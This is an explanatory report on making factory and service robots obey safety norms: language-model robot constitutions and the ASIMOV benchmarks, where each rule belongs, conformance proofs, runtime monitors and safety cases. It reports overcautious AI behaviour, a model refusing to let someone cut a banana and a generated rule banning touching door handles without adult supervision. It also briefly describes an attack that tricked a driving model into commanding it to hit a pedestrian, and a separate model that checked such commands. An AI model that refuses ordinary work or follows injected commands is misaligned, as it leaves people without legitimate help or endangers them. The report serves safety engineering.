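A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers include in the instructions for a foundation model, a large AI model with broad training. The model can then check whether a command would break a rule. A constitution can include norms that are very hard to formalise, because no one has to define "fragile" or "disrespectful" in terms of sensor readings. If it is short, workers can also read and change it easily.

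At Google DeepMind, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, created the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well models make such judgements. It has three parts:

- **Pictures.** The researchers started with ordinary pictures from robots and from cameras that people wore. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for the scene. The researchers also collected a smaller set of pictures by hand, with instructions such as putting a finger under an object, which nobody can judge without looking at the picture.
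- **Injuries.** A model turned reports from about 100 US hospital emergency departments into questions. In one, a man slicing carrots forgets to use the guard on his slicer. The model could make a question harder by adding a detail that reversed the right answer.
- **Dilemmas.** These pose ethical conflicts, some of them from science fiction.

The collection contains almost 3 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. The alignment rate is the share of these labels that a model matches.

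The picture process also generated rules. After one edit added a chainsaw to a table, for example, the model wrote that it should never point a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers combined these rules into one set, adding a new rule only if the set did not already cover it and it did not conflict with the others. They then had a model repeatedly invent a situation in which a rule gave a bad result and rewrite the rule to handle it. This produced an exception that would allow surgery when applied to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human.

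One study compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used a normal test and an adversarial one, in which the model had to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
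| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average of the two tests, and the same average without a constitution is 58.6%. In the normal test, the constitution that did best on average added only about 4 percentage points, and the 32 unamended rules did worse than no rules. For the injury questions alone, the rate rose from 89.7% to 94.7% with six generated rules. That is a difference of about eight questions, since people had labelled only 163.

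The adversarial gain is much larger, but the comparison is not quite fair. Sermanet and colleagues asked the model with a constitution whether an instruction broke the rules, but asked the model without one whether the instruction was undesirable. They acknowledge that this puts the model without rules at a disadvantage. They plausibly attribute the rest of the gain to the fact that a specific rule, such as staying inside a fenced area, leaves little room for a model's own judgment of good and bad. A factory should therefore prefer specific rules to a general instruction to be careful.

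Specific rules also make a constitution longer. The best constitution has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and no works council would check it line by line. An amended set of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3% and seems a much better choice.

In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because it counted the banana as a fragile item. Another odd failure was a generated rule that prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. The researchers want people to review every constitution and adapt it to the site, for example by adding a rule that a factory robot freezes when people are around. They also state that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

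A second model can check commands before the robot acts on them. Sermanet and colleagues tested this on seven driving situations in which an earlier attack had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. Without a constitution, the checking model caught five of the seven. It caught all seven when prompted to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they support keeping the checker separate from the model that gives the commands.

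### Later versions of the benchmark

The second version of ASIMOV, which Jindal and colleagues published in September 2025, added videos and robot-specific limits. On average, three leading models at the time correctly named the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios. They did worse as the tasks came closer to acting in the real world. The best models correctly judged the effect of an action in 74% of cases. Accuracy was 27 percentage points lower on videos than on text for one model and 40 points lower for another. When the models had to point to objects in a picture while respecting a robot's physical limits, they broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower.

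*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer robot model is significantly better at following safety instructions and detecting people. In the reported tests, the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work when the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when uncertain. This benchmark is closer to what a factory needs, although *ARC* points out that it does not certify a complete system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

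Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including any area where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Parada says the company combines AI safety methods with traditional physical safety measures. A buyer therefore should not use the model in place of a safety controller.

### Why a high score is weak evidence about motion

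A model that answers questions correctly has shown that it can recognise a danger in a description or a picture. A robot beside a worker also has to recognise the danger in time, choose a suitable movement and carry it out. The model that scores well may not control the robot's movements. Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, plans the steps of a task and leaves the movements to another model. Chen and colleagues show that a model that controls movement can get better at a dangerous movement while learning a harmless one.

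*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, notes that a static text test is of limited use because a single action can immediately change the risks around a robot. Timing also matters. In the 2025 video test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, the gap between the parts robot at full speed and a person walking towards it shrinks by 2.7 metres. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds for the newer model, but in a different test, where the model had to find the moment when something happens in a task.

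The required reliability is also far beyond what these benchmarks can measure. Suppose a model makes one safety judgement per trip and gets 99.9% of them right. At 30 trips an hour, it makes a mistake about every 33 hours, though most of these mistakes would probably be harmless. The default standard for a protective stop is less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is 30 million trips at that pace. Even a perfect score on 1,140 questions could not rule out an error rate of about one in 400.

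A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot identify the danger in a picture is unlikely to avoid it while moving. A factory can therefore use these benchmarks to reject models but not to approve them.

### Places for three of the parts robot's norms

**Contact force** belongs in the safety controller because the limit is a number that applies in every situation, and exceeding it can injure someone. An enforcer would also be too slow. Suppose the arm pins a worker's chest against a bench while moving at 0.25 metres per second. With the stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre used earlier, the force reaches the limit of 140 newtons after 5.6 millimetres, or about 22 milliseconds. If the arm kept moving for the 76 milliseconds that SLEEC@run.time takes on average, the force would rise to about 475 newtons. The safety controller should therefore measure the force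 and stop the motors itself. No learning system, constitution or uploaded rule should be able to change the limit.

**The exit route** is better suited to an enforcer, because the rule for clearing it during a fire alarm has conditions, exceptions and a fallback. The robot has 20 seconds to start moving, so a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. An enforcer also lets the factory upload a new rule if the hall's layout changes, without changing the rest of the robot.

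The enforcer should only be able to request movement. The safety controller still has to enforce the distance to people, so that a faulty rule cannot send the robot into a crowd. The planner should never choose an exit route as a place to wait, so that the emergency rule is needed less often. The enforcer should run on the robot itself, since a fire could cut the Wi-Fi. If the enforcer crashes during an alarm, the robot may be left standing in front of the exit, so a separate timer should call the fire warden whenever the enforcer stops responding.

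**Courtesy in passing** can go in the planner as a preference. Workers may not want the robot to come up from behind or to squeeze past two people carrying a panel. As long as the hard limits hold, a mistake here annoys people but does not injure them, so weaker assurance is acceptable. The planner could count an approach from behind as 10 extra seconds of driving, so the robot would take a detour of up to 10 seconds to avoid one. Each site could choose its own number. Training the robot on recordings of how workers pass each other might produce more natural behaviour, but it would require recording the workers, who have already rejected stored pictures.

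The planner cannot detect when someone is tightening a bolt and does not want to be disturbed. A language-based model could, with a written instruction such as "Wait if the person at the bench is in the middle of a delicate task." The model should be able to make the robot slow down, wait or take another route, but never drive faster or closer. With waiting capped at 20 seconds, a misjudgement would do little harm. But if the model runs on a supplier's servers, pictures of the workers leave the building, and a model small enough to run on the robot may make more mistakes. The factory would also have to confirm that the supplier's terms allow even this limited use beside people. The factory could start with the planner alone and, after three months, ask the workers whether the robot interrupts them often enough to justify adding the model.

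## Testing compliance and revising the rules when norms change

Even a rule implemented in a suitable part of the robot can fail, for example because another task delays the response or a sensor gives a wrong reading. Engineers have four kinds of evidence about whether a finished system complies, ranked in the table by how much of the system's possible behaviour they cover.

| Evidence | What it covers | What it can miss |
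|---|---|---|
| Proof on a model | Everything the modelled design could do | Differences between the model and the machine |
| Simulation | The situations that somebody simulates | Whatever the simulator leaves out, such as glare or dust |
| Monitored operation | What the real machine does during monitoring | Rare events, and events that its sensors don't register |
| Incident records | Harm and near misses that somebody reported | Everything that nobody noticed or reported |

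Only the last two rows of the table always use evidence from the machine at work, so a factory needs evidence from both the top and the bottom of the table. Benjumea and colleagues proved that the safety program in the nuclear inspection robot they built reacts to a close obstacle, but only the simulation showed how often it would have to react.

### A proof that exposed a late emergency call

To prove that a design complies, engineers first describe it as a state machine, a diagram of the conditions it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Software then checks every sequence of events that the design allows. In the definition given by Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), roughly stated, a design conforms to a rule if the rule permits every sequence, including its timing, once the events that the rule doesn't mention are removed. If the rule doesn't permit a sequence, the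 software shows it as a counterexample.

Calinescu and colleagues give a counterexample for their home-care robot, ALMI. Its rule R3 required a call for help within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user did not assent. In one candidate design, the engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The software found this sequence:

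| Minutes after the robot finds the user | Event |
|---|---|
| −1 | It is mealtime and the user is not busy, so the robot tells them |
| 0 | The robot is fetching ingredients when it finds the user on the floor |
| 3 | It abandons the fetching |
| 5 | It registers that the user assents, and calls for help |

The call comes a minute late. Fetching takes three of the five minutes, so the design would have complied if the robot had dropped the task within two minutes. The engineers should also find out what happens in the other two minutes, because the robot could have asked for assent immediately.

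Getir Yaman and colleagues found similar faults in two other designs. A firefighting drone broke one of the two rules they checked. When its battery ran low, it flew home without checking again for people near the fire, whom it should have warned. A robot that helps people dress broke one of its five rules. That rule gave the user two minutes to agree to another attempt before the robot called for support, but a separate requirement gave every support call a one-minute deadline. An expert decided that one minute was too strict, so the deadline was changed instead of the rule. The checks took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for the dressing robot.

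However, the drone had nine valid rules, and the proof gives no evidence about the other seven because they referred to abilities that the drone's model lacked.

### What the proof assumes about sensors

These proofs assume that every sensor reading is immediate and correct. The clock for R3 starts when the robot registers the fall, which may be later than the fall. If the camera software needed a minute to recognise a fall, a design that called after exactly four minutes would pass the check, but the user would have waited five. Benjumea and colleagues similarly replaced the scanner's data with a simple belief that an obstacle was too close, which leaves out sensor noise.

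The gap can be much larger for the parts robot. If it passes bench 12 every 20 minutes, a worker who collapses just after it has gone by will lie there for almost 20 minutes before the 30-second deadline for alerting the first-aider begins. The proof would still be valid, but the factory can't rely on the robot to find injured workers.

The proof also applies to the design and not directly to the machine. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) likewise describes conformance as a check on software design models. Tools can generate control code from a verified model, which helps keep the code consistent with the model. But Getir Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify a system in advance if it learns or adapts in operation.

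### How much simulation and operation can show

If a simulated robot obeys a rule in all 3,000 of 3,000 independent encounters, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. This holds for real encounters only if the simulated ones resemble them. Calinescu and colleagues think digital twins could help, but say researchers still have to link such simulations formally to the rules.

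Monitoring the parts robot in operation provides evidence from real encounters, but slowly. The robot would have to run for 3 million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure of its protective stop to show with the same confidence that such failures happen less than once per million hours. Monitoring is therefore better suited to everyday events, such as late deliveries, and the factory has to rely on proofs and component tests for rare failures.

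### Monitoring when the measurements are uncertain

A monitor that can only report "obeyed" or "broken" will sometimes give a verdict that the observations don't support. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a third verdict, written "?", for observations compatible with both. For example, if the parts robot found a person 12 seconds ago and has not yet alerted the first-aider, the verdict is "?" until the alert goes out or the 30-second deadline passes. Without a deadline, a monitor could never report a breach, because the robot might still send the alert later.

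Measurement error is another reason. The parts robot has to stop at least 2 metres from a person on the floor. Suppose its distance reading can be wrong by 15 centimetres either way:

| Measured distance | Possible margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 m | +0.05 to +0.35 m | Obeyed |
| 2.05 m | −0.10 to +0.20 m | Unknown |
| 1.80 m | −0.35 to −0.05 m | Broken |

A monitor that can only record a rule as obeyed or violated would count undecided cases as obeyed. Over 1,000 stops, it might report 98% compliance when the robot had certainly complied in 900 cases, certainly failed in 20, and the other 80 were undecided. The true compliance rate would be somewhere between 90% and 98%.

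*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to predictions by calculating the lowest and highest score a rule could have, given everywhere another vehicle might go. The verdict is true if the whole range is zero or above, false if the whole range is below zero, and undefined if the range spans zero.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, tested the method on model ships in a laboratory pool. A 1-metre tugboat had to notice when it was about to meet a 2.6-metre drillship, head-on or crossing, and turn away. They prepared the monitor in four steps:

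1. They made about 100 runs in the pool and calculated the forces from waves and other disturbances that their computer model of the ship had left out.
2. They added disturbances from this range to the model and simulated 1,500 paths for each of four speed ranges.
3. They drew the smallest ellipses that contained the simulated positions at each moment, up to 2.5 seconds ahead.
4. They simulated another 1,500 paths to test the ellipses. With almost complete confidence, at least 95.5% of paths generated in this way stay inside.

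A positive score here means an encounter is coming. The tugboat turned away as soon as the upper end of the range became positive, so it treated "unknown" as "yes". This follows the COLREGs' rule for cases of doubt, and the range defines doubt in terms a machine can use.

The researchers compared this monitor with one that used only the ships' current positions and speeds, and one that predicted a single path for the drillship. Each had 40 trials, half of them in waves. Converted from the published rates, the results were:

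| Monitor | Encounters | Missed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current positions and speeds | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Single predicted path | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Range of predicted paths | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with the single path is fairly good evidence for including uncertainty. The advantage over the simplest monitor is only one fewer collision in 40 trials, which could easily be chance, and the simplest monitor reacted earlier on average in three of the four test conditions. Even no collisions in 40 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 7%.

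The ships' positions also came from a motion-capture system that no ship has at sea. The guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same between data collection and use, but in two of the 60 trials with waves, the disturbances fell outside the assumed range. Every trial included an encounter, so the study did not measure how often the tugboat would turn away for no reason. A factory would need that figure before it let "unknown" stop a robot. The monitor updated only 1.4 times a second, and at full speed the parts robot covers 1.4 metres between updates. A monitor this slow could log the robot's compliance but not trigger protective stops.

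A monitor cannot detect what its sensors miss, so the factory needs a second source of information, such as a test in which someone places a dummy behind a pallet.

### Assembling the evidence into an argument

An assurance argument, often called a safety case, breaks a claim about the system into smaller claims and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. A reader can then challenge one part without judging the whole system.

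Take the claim "If a person without a repair sign lies on the floor in view of the cameras, the first-aider gets the location within 30 seconds." With invented test results, the argument could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds is soon enough | Minutes of the group, agreed with the first-aiders | A first-aider is on duty |
| The cameras recognise the person within 5 seconds | 300 trials with a dummy, no failures | The dummy resembles a real worker |
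| The robot sends the alert within 10 more seconds, whatever it is doing | Conformance check of the design | The installed software matches the model |
| The alert arrives within 10 more seconds | 500 test alerts, the slowest in 8 seconds | The network still works in an emergency |

The three delays add up to 25 seconds, which leaves 5 to spare. Recognition and transmission use up part of the 30 seconds, so the engineers have to check the design against 10. The 300 trials support a failure rate below 1%, so the argument should not imply that the cameras never miss anyone.

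The safety argument should also state the known exceptions, such as a fitter who faints beside a fresh repair sign. Benjumea and colleagues add that a full safety argument must define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. A robot that stops 2 metres from an injured worker may block the stretcher, so the argument also needs a claim about where the robot waits.

### What outsiders can check

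An outside auditor can rerun the conformance check, compare the installed software version with the one in the argument, and trace ten randomly chosen rules from their source to a test result. A worker representative can do many checks without technical training, such as laying a dummy on the floor and timing the alert, or pressing the pause button to see whether the robot waits.

They can also check that the evidence doesn't reveal too much. Bollig calls a system opaque if an observer can never tell from what they observe that a secret event has happened. The works agreement for the parts robot allows hourly totals for groups of at least six benches. But if only one of the six has a worker on the night shift, the group's total is that worker's speed, so the requirement should specify at least six occupied benches.

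### Tracing a change to the rules it affects

Norms, the robot and the hall all change after the robot enters service. Robotics and Automation News (2026) notes that risks often come from how people use, reconfigure or maintain a robot over time. The American standard for users of industrial mobile robots, ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), therefore covers managing changes to both the robot application and its surroundings. The standard belongs to a series that, according to ANSI, has one part for the manufacturer, one for deployment at a particular site and one for the user.

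To find the affected rules, the factory needs a register with one line per rule. Each line should give the source and its date, who can change the rule, the abilities and site conditions it depends on, its place in the machine, and its tests. The type of change determines where to look:

| Change | Column to search | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New law | Source | Every limit that relies on a standard listed under the old Machinery Directive |
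| New agreement | Source | The cap on deliveries to one worker |
| Move to another site | Site conditions | Braking distance on a smoother floor |
| Software update | Abilities and place in the machine | A new version of the person detector |

The procedure could then be:

1. Record the change, the date it takes effect and who is responsible for dealing with it.
2. Search the register for the rules that depend on it.
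3. Add every rule that shares an event or ability with one of these.
4. Revise the rules with the people who agreed them, and check the rule set again for conflicts.
5. Repeat every test whose assumptions have changed, and update the assurance argument.
6. Check whether the change requires a new conformity assessment.
7. Get the second signature, install the new version and keep the old one in case the new one fails.

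The third step adds less work than it seems to. The 21 rules for the dressing robot form 210 pairs, but Getir Yaman and colleagues had to compare only 49, because the two rules in each of the other pairs had no abilities in common.

A change can break a claim without affecting the wording of any rule. If a new person detector misses fewer people but takes 12 seconds instead of 5, the alert takes up to 32 seconds and is late. Rerunning the proof would not reveal this, because the design model is the same. Similarly, if the robot moves to a hall with a smoother floor, where it brakes half as hard, its safety distance at full speed grows from 4.32 to 6.92 metres. The duty to stop before reaching a person is unchanged, but a robot still using the old distance would violate it.

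Engineers can sometimes reuse old data when a rule changes. Krasowski and colleagues kept the prediction of movements separate from the rule, so they could change a simulated drone's height limit without collecting new samples.

Software can also fail to implement a revised rule correctly. Calinescu and colleagues changed R3 so that only a responsive person can refuse help. But they describe the software guardrail for the revised rule as blocking the call unless the person assents or a more urgent rule applies. This description may only be shorthand, but an engineer who followed it literally would again leave an unconscious user without help. The factory should therefore keep every test that exposed a fault and repeat it after each change.

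### When the robot's authorisation ends in mid-task

A change can also take away the robot's permission to work. A supervisor may cancel a job, or a works agreement may expire while the arm is holding a box over a bench. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, so somebody has to approve a way out of each action in advance. Withdrawn authority differs from a fault or a hazard because a safe action can still be unauthorised, so the parts robot must not finish its round just because nobody is in danger.

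Its exits should therefore include only the movements needed to leave things safe:

| What the robot is doing | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Driving through the hall | Stop at the nearest marked waiting place |
| Holding a box over a bench | Put the box on the shelf within 5 seconds and withdraw the arm |
| Handing over a part that a worker is touching | Hold still until the worker has taken the part or let go |
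| Standing on an exit route during a fire alarm | Clear the route under the evacuation rules, then stop |

The emergency stop still has to work immediately during any of these exits. Losing the supervisor's terminal needs different treatment, because the robot then has to stop within 2 seconds and can't finish putting down the box. The gripper should hold the box even without power.

Existing standards may already define some of these exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a standard set of machine states from the packaging industry, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, but advises checking whether they cover every action. He recommends withdrawing authority at random points and comparing what the machine does with the approved plan. Random tests can miss short actions. If handing over a part takes 2 seconds of a 120-second trip, 100 random withdrawals have a 19% chance of all missing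 the handover, so the tester should also interrupt each action deliberately. The records should show how quickly the withdrawal reached the motors, who approved the exit and what authority the robot had throughout.

### Signs of failure

A compliance rate near 100% can be misleading, so the factory should also check how often each rule applied, how many verdicts were unknown, and how many rules had no test. A report covering only the drone's two checked rules would give a very different impression from one that also listed the seven unchecked rules.

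If one trip in 20 ends in a nuisance stop, the parts robot stops needlessly 12 times in an eight-hour shift, and somebody will eventually tape over a sensor to prevent the stops. Workers have taken much greater risks. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes a maintenance worker in Japan who climbed over a safety fence in 1981, when opening it would have cut the robot's power. The robot killed him, and his colleagues did not know how to switch it off. In 1984 an American operator crossed a safety rail to clear away scrap metal, three weeks after a one-week robotics course, and the back end of the robot crushed him.

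Nuisance stops are partly a result of caution. In simulations by Dietrich and colleagues, doubling how far ahead the monitor looked for a collision made the ship turn away after 4.0 seconds instead of 6.8. The factory should ask workers which stops seem pointless and fix the causes before workers find ways around them. A sudden drop in stops without a software change may mean that someone has disabled a sensor.

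Tests of the robot do not cover the employer's promise not to penalise anyone for pausing it. Counting how often workers press the pause button, without recording names, gives a clue to whether they trust that promise. If the count falls from 40 a week to 3 while the pace stays the same, workers may have become afraid to use the button, and the works council can ask them in an anonymous survey. Incident records are unlikely to show the problem, because a worker who is afraid to press the button will probably not file a report about it either.
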